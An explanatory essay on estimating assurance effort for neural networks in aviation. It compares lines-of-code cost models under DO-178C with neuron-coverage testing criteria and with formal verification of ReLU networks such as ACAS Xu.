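# Whether assurance effort for neural networks scales with parameters, behaviors or deployment scope

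## How the cost of certified software is estimated

Assurance is the work of producing and reviewing evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers who build aircraft software have to budget for this work before they start. They estimate it from cost drivers, which are measurable quantities, such as the number of lines of code, that help predict effort. A neural network's behavior comes mostly from its parameters, the numbers set during training, and it is not obvious which quantity, if any, could replace lines of code as a cost driver. It could be the number of parameters, the range of things the network does, the ways it can cause harm, or the variety of places where people use it. These quantities can change independently, since developers can make a network a hundred times larger for the same task or give it a new task without adding parameters.

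### Levels, requirements and traces

Aviation has unusually explicit rules about how much evidence software needs. Developers of airborne software mostly follow DO-178C, a standard that the US non-profit RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011 and that aviation regulators accept as a way of showing compliance. Engineers first work out what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed, then assign the function a development assurance level (DAL), from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no safety effect. The level determines how many of the standard's objectives the developer must meet and how many of those require a check by someone other than the author.

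| Level | Effect of failure | Objectives | Needing independent checks | Structural coverage | Lines of code per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | MC/DC | 3–12 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Decision | 8–20 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Statement | 15–40 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | None | 25–64 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | None | – |

Most of the objectives concern requirements. A requirement is a verifiable statement of something the software must do, usually recognizable by the word "shall". Developers break high-level requirements down into low-level ones that are detailed enough to code from. They must also maintain traceability, a recorded link from each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and back. Reviewers can follow these links forward to find requirements that nobody implemented, and backward to find code that no requirement calls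 for.

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, cite the standard's definition of assurance as the actions that give confidence that a product or process satisfies given requirements. This is narrower than the definition above. A unit of assurance is anything for which a developer must provide separate evidence. Under DO-178C, the most important unit is the requirement, and the code is another.

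### Structural coverage

Software can pass every test written from its requirements even if some of its code never runs. Structural coverage is the share of a program's internal parts (statements, branches, conditions) that a set of tests exercises. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, explain why aviation uses this measure in addition to tests for each requirement. Two engineers can write different code from the same requirement. For example, one may detect a red stop light by reading the red lamp, and another by checking that neither green nor yellow is on. A tester who works only from the requirement doesn't know which version was written. Code that no test reaches may also do something nobody intended.

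DO-178C requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), its strictest kind of coverage, only at Level A. Suppose a program sounds an alarm if a door is open (condition A) or the cabin pressure is low (condition B). The whole expression "A or B" is a decision. Plain decision coverage requires the decision to be true once and false once, so it is enough to test an open door and then a closed door, both with normal pressure. Both tests would still pass if the programmer had forgotten to check the pressure. MC/DC would catch this mistake because the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

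| Test | Door open (A) | Pressure low (B) | Alarm (A or B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | False | True |
| 2 | False | True | True |
| 3 | False | False | False |

Only the door changes between tests 1 and 3, and only the pressure changes between tests 2 and 3. The alarm changes in both cases. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, whereas trying every combination takes 2^n. For ten conditions, that is 11 tests against 1,024. The amount of testing MC/DC requires therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of conditions that programmers wrote.

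MC/DC still takes a lot of effort. *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion* (Dupuy and Leveson, 2000) measured that effort on the attitude-control software of a scientific satellite, about 6,000 lines of C. MC/DC took about 40% of the total testing time, and the extra tests found important errors that functional testing had missed. Dupuy and Leveson stress that this is a single program, but companies rarely publish such details, so there is little other data.

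### From size to effort

The best-known formula for turning size into effort is COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, which the software engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981 and revised with colleagues in 2000 as COCOMO II:

effort = A × size^E × (product of the effort multipliers)

Effort is measured in person-months of 152 hours, and size in thousands of lines of code. A is a constant fitted to past projects. The exponent E reflects five judgments about the project, including how familiar the work is and how rigid the process is. When E is above 1, large projects take more effort per line than small ones. Seventeen multipliers then raise or lower the result for factors such as required reliability, complexity and the programmers' skill. NASA's *SWE-015*, the cost-estimation page of the agency's software handbook, describes lines of code as the most common measure of size. It also warns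 that early estimates can be off by a factor of four. NASA wants its more critical projects to use two cost models once they reach $2 million.

A Brazilian company used COCOMO II to plan the Level A software of a fly-by-wire system, in which computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. Its engineers expected 140,000 lines. Their ratings gave an exponent of 1.1107, so that doubling the size would multiply the effort by about 2.16. They set the multiplier for required reliability at 1.26, for complexity at 1.34, and for programmer capability at 0.76, since the programmers were experienced. All the multipliers together, leaving out the one for a compressed schedule, came to 1.767:

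2.94 × 140^1.1107 × 1.767 ≈ 1,257 person-months

The project took 1,780 person-months of effort and lasted 54 months instead of the planned 30.6. The published analysis puts the error in effort at 40%, which is roughly the overrun as a share of the estimate; as a share of the actual effort it is 29%. The analysts attribute the error to COCOMO II leaving out much of what DO-178C demands, such as independent reviews and coverage analysis. This is plausible, since verification needed more people than any other process, 55 at its peak, and 43 of the 71 objectives concern it. But the finished software had about 170,000 lines, and the same formula with that size gives roughly 1,560 person-months, so more than half of the error came from misjudging the size. With the right number of lines, the formula would have come within about 15% of the actual effort, even though it was general-purpose and uncalibrated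 and the software was unusually demanding.

Lines of code are hard to estimate before the code is written, and they capture little of the work of specifying a whole system. COSYSMO, the Constructive Systems Engineering Cost Model, keeps the form of COCOMO but replaces lines of code with four counts: system requirements, major interfaces, critical algorithms and operational scenarios. A presentation by the USC Center for Software Engineering (2003) gives the equation with 14 multipliers, and Dassault Systèmes (2023) still uses the same four counts. Softstar Systems, which sells an estimating tool, gives an example project with 100 requirements of standard weight and average conditions. The effort is 38.55 × 100^1.06, or 5,082 person-hours, about 51 hours for each requirement.

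Counting requirements proved harder than writing the cost equation. *Sea Level Requirements as Systems Engineering Size Metrics* (Valerdi and Raj, 2005) reports that a simple total did not measure size reliably, so the model weights each requirement for complexity, volatility and degree of reuse. The level of detail matters even more. In the paper's illustration, a customer's objectives become 10 requirements for the prime contractor, 100 for a subcontractor and 1,000 one tier further down, all for the same system. One requirement for a US air-traffic system was to check the format, logic and validity of incoming data. The paper splits it into three because each of three message types needs its own verification. Without an agreed rule for what counts as one requirement, the estimate could be out by a factor of ten or a hundred. Anyone who proposes to count the tasks, hazards or contexts of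 a neural network faces the same problem, with less established practice to draw on.

### What a line costs

The lines-per-day figures in the table of levels come from a study for Eurocontrol, the European air-traffic organization, of flight-critical radio communications under DO-178B, the previous edition of the standard. Philip Koopman, an engineer who writes on embedded software, reproduced them in *Cost of highly safety critical software* (2018). If these figures are right, a line at Level A costs between five and eight times as much as a line at Level D. The fly-by-wire project produced 170,000 lines in 270,560 hours, or about five lines per eight-hour day, which is within the range for Level A. But in *Functional Safety*, a collection of such figures from the engineering firm Solcept, Andreas Stucki attributes the study to the avionics maker Rockwell Collins and notes that its "industry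 averages" have no known source.

Most other public estimates come from vendors selling to people worried about certification costs. In *Coverity*, a white paper for a code-analysis tool, Uchenick estimates that DO-178 certification costs $25 to $100 per line, and perhaps double that for the most critical code. He also describes a recent certification with about 1,300 requirements and says that developers typically write one test procedure for every two to four requirements, which implies about 325 to 650 procedures. Stucki estimates 400 to 2,500 person-hours per thousand lines at Levels A and B and 125 to 500 at Levels C and D, and suggests one hour per line as a rough first guess.

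Hilderman, whose firm advises companies on DO-178C, gives much smaller cost differences in *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits*. He puts Level D at only 15% above ordinary commercial development of medium quality, Level C at 35% above Level D, and Level A barely above Level B. He reasons that thorough tests of low-level requirements, which Level C already needs, exercise most of the branches that Level B requires tests to cover. His percentages are hard to reconcile with a five- to eightfold spread from Level D to Level A, and neither side shows the data that would settle the disagreement. The sources differ on how much the level changes the cost of a given amount of software, but all agree that it does, and most express that cost per line.

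### Why lines work, and what a network lacks

Lines of code are a proxy for certification effort because each line of hand-written software records a human decision. Someone has to trace the line to a requirement and review it, and a test has to run it. If the line adds a condition to a decision, MC/DC calls for roughly one more test. The proxy is rough, as Solcept concedes, and NASA has its estimators count new, reused and modified code separately because their costs differ so much.

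Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers a neural network learns during training. A developer chooses the network's architecture and supplies examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights step by step until the outputs are good enough. Nobody chooses the value of a particular weight, and no requirement specifies it. Yet most of the network's function depends on the weights. In *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) consider the exact parameters at least as important as the code that processes them. A simple layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, but a few lines of code can do the multiplication and addition needed to run it. Doubling both the inputs and the outputs quadruples the number of weights without changing the code.

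The usual certification methods are therefore hard to apply to neural networks. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to trace individual weights to the functions they serve, and they point out that a single random input can run every line of a network's code, which makes ordinary code coverage nearly uninformative. DO-178C has a category for numbers that affect how a program behaves without being part of its code, such as configuration tables. A developer who uses this category must verify all the behavior the numbers produce. That is feasible for a small table, but Dmitriev and colleagues rule it out for a large network.

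*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that the low-level design is missing, because the training process and the weights replace source code and the requirements document specifies neither. It also treats non-deterministic output as an obstacle to certification. That objection is weaker for a network whose weights are frozen before flight and which gives the same output for the same input, but freezing the weights does not restore the trace.

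The gap matters less at Level D, where the objectives about low-level requirements do not apply. Dmitriev and colleagues show that a developer can meet all the remaining objectives for a network by writing high-level requirements and testing against them, without tracing any weights. The evidence then concerns what the network does and depends little on its size. From Level C upward the low-level objectives apply, so estimators have to decide what to count.

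### Four candidates for a cost driver

One aviation use that Dmitriev and colleagues list is a neural network that examines camera images for debris on a runway. The network's behavior is what it does on a class of inputs or tasks, described from outside, such as how often it spots a loose bolt on wet tarmac. Its operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which the developers intend it to work, perhaps paved runways in daylight. The operational profile gives the probability that each kind of input within that domain occurs in actual use.

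A hazard is a system state or event that can lead to harm, such as a missed object or a false alarm at a bad moment. A deployment context is one combination of place, users, task, tools and interface. The detector on a pilot's display at one airport is in a different context from the same detector in a maintenance truck at another. The detector's deployment scope is the set of all its contexts and the amount of use in each. Its developers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the detector is safe enough for a given use in a given context.

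The detector's developers could change it in four ways. They could retrain it for the same job with ten times as many parameters. They could extend it to work at night and to recognize animals, which would enlarge the space of inputs and tasks. They could connect it to the brakes, which would add hazards because a false alarm would stop an aircraft. Or they could sell it to a second airport, which would add a deployment context. If one of these quantities drives assurance effort in the way that lines of code do, effort should rise with that quantity and stay roughly flat when the others change. In practice, a change seldom affects only one quantity. A second airport probably also brings different lighting and different debris, and the total effort may depend on several of the quantities multiplied together.

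## Neuron coverage and other tests of a network's internal structure

A program is built from lines and branches, and a network is built from neurons. The most direct way to keep the old accounting is therefore to count neurons. A neuron is a small unit that multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The most common function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test pushes above a chosen threshold t:

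neuron coverage = (neurons with output above t in at least one test) / (all neurons)

Neuron coverage was proposed as a replacement for code coverage, which often reaches its maximum with a single input. In one experiment, ten random inputs were tried on each of 15 networks that classified images, steered cars or detected malware. The inputs ran every line of the networks' Python code, but at a threshold of 0.75 they activated at most about a third of a network's neurons, and only 0.3% in the image classifier ResNet-50.

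### A small example

*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the weights of a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x and y, and two hidden layers of three neurons each. The first layer computes A1 = 4x + y, A2 = −2y and A3 = y − x. The second computes B1 = 2·A1 − 7·A2 + A3, B2 = 3·A1 + 6·A2 − 5·A3 and B3 = −A1 + 4·A2 + 9·A3. Each neuron replaces a negative result with zero.

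| Test | Input (x, y) | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.3, −0.1) | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 8 |

With a threshold of zero, test 1 activates four of the six neurons, so coverage is 67%. Test 2 adds B3 and test 3 adds A3, bringing coverage to 100%. Tests 2 and 3 alone would also have reached 100%. If the tester raises the threshold to 2.5, the same three tests on the same network cover only B1, B2 and B3, or 50%. The network's task doesn't determine which threshold is right.

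### Finer criteria and what they count

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) soon proposed stricter measures in *DeepGauge*. They first ran the training data through a network and recorded each neuron's lowest and highest output. Their k-multisection coverage divides that range into k equal sections and requires at least one test to produce an output in each section. Boundary coverage requires tests that push each neuron's output below its recorded minimum and above its recorded maximum. Top-k coverage requires each neuron to be among the k most active in its layer at least once.

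Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC, aviation's check that each condition can change a decision by itself, by treating a neuron as the decision and the neurons in the previous layer as the conditions. Tests 1 and 2 in the table cover the pair A1–B1 because A1 and B1 both switch off between the two tests, while A2 stays on and A3 stays off.

Each of these criteria sets a number of test obligations, each of which at least one test must meet. Sun and colleagues tried their method on networks including one that recognizes handwritten digits and has hidden layers of 87, 33 and 62 neurons. The table gives the number of obligations for those layers and for the same layers at twice the width.

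| Criterion | Obligations | 87, 33, 62 neurons | Twice as wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron or top-k coverage | One per neuron | 182 | 364 |
| Boundary coverage | Two per neuron | 364 | 728 |
| k-multisection, k = 1,000 | k per neuron | 182,000 | 364,000 |
| MC/DC-style pairs | One per pair of neurons in adjacent layers | 4,917 | 19,668 |
| Every on/off pattern | Up to 2^n for n neurons | About 6 × 10^54 | About 4 × 10^109 |

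The pairs are the most interesting case for estimating effort because, in a fully connected network, there is one obligation per weight. Every neuron in such a network feeds every neuron in the next layer, with exactly one weight between each pair. Under this criterion, assurance effort would therefore scale with parameter count. Sun and colleagues also tried keeping only the ten largest weights into each neuron. This gave similar coverage and found a similar share of errors, and it makes the obligations grow with the number of neurons instead.

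However, more obligations do not necessarily require more tests. Every input gives every neuron some output, so a single test can meet one obligation for each neuron. *DeepGini* (2019) points out that almost all single tests therefore get the same k-multisection score. If each neuron's range is divided into 1,000 sections (k = 1,000), covering them all takes at least 1,000 tests whether the network has a hundred neurons or a million, though larger networks may need more in practice.

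In *DeepXplore*, testing time also rose much more slowly than network size. Using a laptop, Pei and colleagues generated tests until they reached full neuron coverage, which took 6.6 seconds for a digit reader with 52 neurons and 42.7 seconds for ResNet-50, which they count as having 94,059. ResNet-50 therefore had about 1,800 times as many neurons but took six and a half times as long. The comparison is rough because the two networks handle different images and the team left out the fully connected layers, where some neurons were very hard to activate.

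Testing pairs takes more computation. On small networks, Sun and colleagues solved an optimization problem for each test they looked for, which took between half a second and a second. On VGG-16, a large image classifier, they used a faster search and sampled 2,000 pairs of neuron groups.

Computers do all of this work, and most of it takes little time. In *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2020) improved the code for measuring k-multisection coverage and cut the time for 10,000 tests from 76 seconds to 3.4 seconds. The cost of certification comes mostly from human work, so a structural criterion would largely determine that cost only if an engineer had to examine each unmet obligation.

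The number of neurons in a network, like the number of requirements, depends on the counting rule. Pei and colleagues list 1,560 neurons for a steering network based on Nvidia's DAVE-2 design. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) lists 82,669 for the same network, 53 times as many. The difference seems to come from the convolutional layers, which slide the same small filter across many positions in an image. Pei's team apparently counted each filter once, while the other team counted it again at every position.

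### Where the comparison with code fails

When a program takes one branch, the lines in the other branch don't run and don't affect the result. In an ordinary network, every neuron computes an output for every input, and the tester sets a threshold for which outputs count as activity. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured the neuron coverage of ordinary test images on eight networks. Average coverage was 86% at a threshold of zero and 1.2% at 0.75. On DenseNet-121, it fell from 96% to 0.16%.

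When tests never run a line of code, an engineer can add a test, add a requirement or delete the line. An engineer can't choose among these fixes in the same way for a neuron that tests never activate, because the neuron doesn't trace back to a requirement. Pei and colleagues illustrate their idea with neurons that detect noses and wheels, but they add in a footnote that one cannot always match a neuron to a particular task. In their test of a digit reader with 268 neurons, each image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, and images of different digits shared 46. This suggests that groups of neurons respond to kinds of input, but an engineer can't use it to decide what to do about a particular inactive neuron.

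High neuron coverage is also easy to reach. Pei and colleagues reached 100%, outside the layers they excluded, starting from 6 to 35 inputs. Sun and colleagues found that a few of their generated tests, none of which exposed an error, were enough for high coverage. A criterion that a few dozen tests can satisfy without exposing an error is a poor guide to when testing is finished.

Stricter criteria can have the opposite problem. A ReLU works like an if-statement with two branches, on and off. Testing each branch separately means covering two cases per neuron, but the network's output depends on which neurons are on together. The closest equivalent to testing every path through a program is testing every on/off pattern. Each added neuron can double the number of patterns, so the six-neuron example has up to 64. Some patterns may be impossible for any input to produce, but Sun and colleagues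 still consider this kind of coverage computationally intractable. Ma and colleagues saw a mild version of the problem when they recorded which neuron was most active in each layer. On each of two large image classifiers, 5,000 test images produced 4,999 different patterns. Because nearly every image produced a new pattern, the count could not be used to decide when to stop testing.

### Whether higher coverage finds more errors

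A crude measure could still be useful if test suites with higher coverage found more errors. The early papers offered some evidence of this, mostly from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the network gets them wrong. When Ma and colleagues added adversarial images to the standard test set for a small digit reader, 10,000-section coverage rose from 39.7% to 52.3%, but this also doubled the number of tests. Yan and colleagues separated the two effects on a similar network. A set of 5,000 ordinary images covered 61.5% of the sections. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised coverage to 65.9%, while adding 5,000 ordinary images instead raised it to 68.8%. Most or all of the increase that Ma and colleagues found may therefore have come from the larger test set.

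Coverage criteria divide the possible inputs into regions, and testers assume that inputs within a region behave alike, so that one test can stand for the rest. In a preliminary exploration, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) found adversarial examples spread throughout these regions, while natural inputs were very sparse. A passing test is then weak evidence about other inputs in its region. The paper concluded that earlier methods had probably found errors because they searched for adversarial inputs, and that high coverage contributed little.

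Harel-Canada and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in 2020. They modified two standard methods for generating adversarial images so that the search also rewarded more even activity across neurons, which raises coverage. They produced 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks. For each combination of network, method and one of four thresholds, they measured the correlation between coverage and success at fooling the network. Of the 64 correlations, only two were strongly positive (0.7 or more), both from the same network, and 33 were negative. In 44 of the 64 combinations, higher coverage also tended to go with less realistic images.

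These results are evidence against using neuron coverage as a target, but they are weaker evidence about coverage in general. The search pursued two goals at once, and as the weight on even activity rose from zero to its maximum, the average success rate fell from 65% to 35%. Competition between the goals may explain some of the negative correlation. Harel-Canada and colleagues say that they do not consider the measure useless and that their warning is about maximizing it.

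Yan and colleagues used a different design and came to a more favorable view. For each of ten pairs of a network and a data set, they built 500 test sets of 800 inputs, with between 0% and 70% of the inputs causing errors. All the sets were the same size, so coverage could not rise just because there were more tests. The structural measures still did poorly. Top-k coverage had a moderate or stronger positive correlation with the share of errors in only 10% of cases. K-multisection coverage usually fell as errors increased, because the error-causing inputs bunched together near the ends of the neurons' ranges.

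Surprise coverage did much better, with correlations of 0.97 or 0.98 on the digit reader. It measures how far the network's internal activity on a test is from its activity on the training data, and divides that distance into sections. Yan and colleagues used 1,000 sections for every network, so the number of obligations did not depend on the network's size. The result calls for some caution because the most surprising inputs may be irrelevant, such as a picture of an apple given to a traffic-sign reader. As the team discarded the most surprising inputs for one network, the correlation fell steadily.

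Yan and colleagues tested six classifiers, varying the number of object classes in the test set while holding its size and error rate fixed. Neuron coverage rose with the number of classes, with correlations between 0.65 and 1.00, but surprise coverage showed no such pattern. They therefore regard the two kinds of measure as complementary, because surprise coverage can steer a search toward errors and structural measures such as neuron coverage can help keep those errors varied, especially if the search starts from only a few classes.

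In *DeepXplore*, Pei and colleagues searched for inputs on which similar networks disagreed. They found 776 when neuron coverage was one of the search's goals, compared with 871 when it was not. But the new images differed more from the originals with coverage included, by an average of 283 units of pixel distance instead of 238. Two further runs showed the same trade-off. Pixel distance is a crude measure of variety, but fewer, more varied failures can be more useful to a developer than many similar ones.

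The correlation with classes is the most informative of these findings for an assurance budget, because neuron coverage seems to largely reflect how varied the test inputs are. A tester can check whether a test set includes all ten digits by counting them, without measuring neuron coverage.

### A coverage score with no maximum

Researchers kept proposing new criteria after these studies. The 2025 survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* lists measures based on clusters of neuron outputs, combinations of neurons within a layer and paths through several layers. One of the most prominent criteria is Neural Coverage, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023 to avoid arbitrary thresholds by using the neurons' continuous outputs directly. For each layer, it averages how much the outputs vary across the tests, singly and in pairs, and then adds the averages across layers.

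Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that the variance-based score of Yuan and colleagues is not really a coverage criterion. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by updating the score only when it increases, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. It ends at 62.5 if the +5 and −5 tests come first and at 100 if they come last. Kim and colleagues shuffled standard test sets 20 times and found that the lowest score for the same tests was as much as 10.4% below the highest. They also found that the last layer supplied more than 89% of the total score in every network they examined.

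The more serious problem for estimating costs is that the score has no upper limit. A project manager can plan for 4,917 pairs, or for 90% of them, but can't tell what share of the work remains when a score stands at 2.8 and could rise indefinitely. Thresholds and sections are arbitrary, but they produce a finite list. Kim and colleagues accept that a continuous score could still help compare test sets or guide automatic test generation.

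Kim and colleagues also partly defend the older criteria. They argue that coverage and the ability to reveal faults are different properties, since a suite of only rare edge cases could expose many faults and still leave most normal behavior untested. A weak correlation with adversarial success therefore does not prove a criterion worthless. They add that researchers have relied too heavily on adversarial examples as stand-ins for faults, when developers also worry about coding mistakes and badly chosen training settings. Both points are fair, but neither demonstrates a link between structural coverage and safety, which a developer would need before presenting coverage as evidence.

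### Coverage without looking inside the network

Some criteria do not use the network's structure. Kim and colleagues describe one, Input Domain Coverage, that uses a variational autoencoder, a separate network that learns to compress each input into a short list of numbers and reconstruct the input from them. Each number is a learned feature that may correspond to something like brightness or the slant of a digit. The criterion measures how many combinations of feature values the tests include. Kim and colleagues report that it correlates strongly with fault detection and complements the structural measures.

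Suppose an autoencoder describes runway images with eight features, and a tester divides each feature into ten ranges and wants tests to cover every combination of ranges for each pair of features. There are 28 pairs with 100 combinations each, so the tests must cover 2,800 combinations. This number is the same for a debris detector with a thousand neurons and one with a billion, and it does not change when the developers retrain the detector. In contrast, testers have to measure structural coverage again whenever the weights change.

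The unit of assurance is now a region of the input space, but the count still depends on how finely each feature is divided. Twenty ranges per feature would give 11,200 obligations instead of 2,800. Someone also still has to show that the autoencoder's features capture the differences that matter for safety, because the autoencoder is itself a trained network. If it learned only from daytime images, tests could cover all 2,800 combinations without including a runway at night. Extending the detector to night work would mean collecting new images, retraining the autoencoder and checking its features again, even if the detector gained no parameters.

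## What drives the cost of proving properties of a network

Tests give evidence only about the inputs tried. Formal verification aims to prove that a network behaves as required on every input in a region. Computers do nearly all of the searching, so verification mostly takes computing time, plus the human work of deciding what to prove.

Researchers often use ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, as an example. Its original design looked up the advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which is a lot of memory for certified avionics, so developers trained 45 small networks totaling less than 3 MB. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It has 300 hidden ReLU neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters, and it scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", or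 a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that testers had run ACAS Xu through 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out a wrong advisory between the tested points.

### From a property to a proof

A property consists of an input region and a condition on the outputs. One ACAS Xu property is that if another aircraft is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict". A program called a verifier searches the region for a counterexample, an input whose output breaks the condition. If the verifier shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

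Proving a property of a ReLU network is easy for any single pattern of on and off neurons, because the network is then a set of linear equations. But 300 neurons have up to 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) patterns. Most verifiers avoid checking them all by using branch and bound, which alternates between estimating the range of possible outputs and splitting the problem into cases.

*Reluplex* uses a tiny network with one input, x, and two hidden ReLU neurons, A = max(x, 0) and B = max(−x, 0). The output is A + B. Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1, and the property is that the output never exceeds 1.5. The verifier first calculates that A and B are each between 0 and 1, so the output is between 0 and 2. These bounds don't prove the property, because they allow A and B to both be 1, which is impossible. The verifier therefore splits on A. If A is on, then x is positive, B is zero and the output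 is at most 1. If A is off, the output equals B, which is also at most 1. Both cases satisfy the property, so the proof is complete. If one case had remained undecided, the verifier would have split it again.

If x could only be between 0.2 and 1, A would always be on and B always off, and the verifier would not need to split. A neuron that can be on or off within the region is called unstable, and only unstable neurons can require splits. Each split also tightens the bounds on other neurons, which can make them stable. On ACAS Xu, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons settled all the others.

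### Unstable neurons

The 45 ACAS Xu networks are all the same size, so the number of parameters cannot explain why one property took Katz and colleagues about 600 times as long to check as another. The property about an aircraft directly ahead took about five minutes and 570 splits per network on average. The other property, which they checked on only one network, took 50 hours and about 548,000 splits.

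The Relusplitter benchmark gives more direct evidence about unstable neurons. It is part of an annual contest between verifiers, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Relusplitter takes a network and a property and produces a new network that computes exactly the same function but has more unstable neurons. The property becomes harder to prove, and verifiers get three times as long to prove it. Verification can therefore take more effort even when a network's behavior, hazards and uses stay the same.

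Larger networks tend to have more neurons that could be unstable, so size still matters indirectly. One of the competition's benchmarks uses image classifiers in a standard and a wider version. Before the competition, the benchmark's proposer ran the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, on 10,000 images per network to try to prove, for each image, that no small change to the pixels would make the network's answer wrong. The table gives the share of attempts that timed out after 1,000 seconds.

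| Image set and largest change per pixel | Standard network | Wider network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 of the pixel range | 6.58% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.34% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2.36% | 4.01% |

Widening the network roughly doubled the timeouts in two cases and made no difference in the third. The 8/255 networks had the fewest timeouts even though their regions were the largest, probably because their developer trained them to withstand larger changes and because they were less accurate. The standard version classified 57% of the original images correctly, compared with 84% for its 2/255 counterpart, and an image that a network already gets wrong needs no search. Training can make a network easier to verify, but it may reduce accuracy.

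### Input dimension and region size

Verifiers can split the input region instead of the neurons. Halving the range of each of ACAS Xu's five inputs gives 32 smaller regions. A small color image from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 values, so halving the range of each would give 2^3,072 regions. Splitting every input is therefore practical only for networks with few inputs, however many parameters they have.

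The competition covers a wide range of both quantities. The people who propose a benchmark choose its time limits, which should normally total no more than six hours.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit per property |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds |
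| TLL Verify Bench (synthetic) | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 10 minutes |
| VGGNet16 (images) | 138 million | About 150,000 | 20 minutes |

The size of the input region matters as well as the number of inputs. In a larger region, more neurons can switch between on and off, and the bounds are looser. Katz and colleagues could not prove in the time available that an ACAS Xu network never advises a strong turn when the aircraft are far apart vertically, and they attributed this partly to the property's large input region. Researchers who verify image classifiers usually keep the region very small. The largest of the 18 VGGNet16 properties allow every pixel to change, but others allow only one.

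### The number of properties

Each property needs its own proof on each network it applies to. The ACAS Xu benchmark has ten properties, four of which apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 proofs. An engineer can write these ten properties because the inputs are physical quantities like distance and speed. For an image classifier, a robustness property covers only small changes to one image, so 10,000 test images need 10,000 proofs. On the wider 2/255 network, α,β-CROWN ran for about 400 hours of computing time on 1,433 images without reaching an answer for any of them.

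In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. A deliberately simple program that never splits a problem into subproblems solved 1,551. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so most of the work beyond what the simple program does goes into proving that no counterexample exists.

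The proposers choose problems that suit the contest, so the 94% is not an estimate of how often verification would succeed in an engineering project. Eight of the 13 tools also returned at least one wrong or unsupported answer, so developers who rely on a verifier would need evidence that it is correct.

Verification of language models is much less advanced. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calculates bounds on the next word predicted by GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. The method succeeded on 20 of 50 samples at one very small region size. These results fall short of proof because the method doubles its bounds as a safety margin, and the factor of two comes from experiments.

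### Whether the cost has to be exponential

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means a proposed counterexample is quick to check by running the network on it, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. No known method is fast on every such problem, and whether one exists is the open question of P versus NP.

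Another competition benchmark shows why verification is hard in general by encoding 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, as networks. Solving a 3-SAT problem means finding true or false values for a set of variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The network has one input per variable, one hidden neuron per condition, and two more neurons per variable to force its input to be 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also be fast on 3-SAT.

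Until October 2026, most researchers accepted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables, n, in the worst case. Researchers usually relied on it, together with translations like the one above, to argue that network verification must take exponential time. OpenAI then refuted the hypothesis, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation. As the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), results that relied on the hypothesis have lost their support but are not necessarily false.

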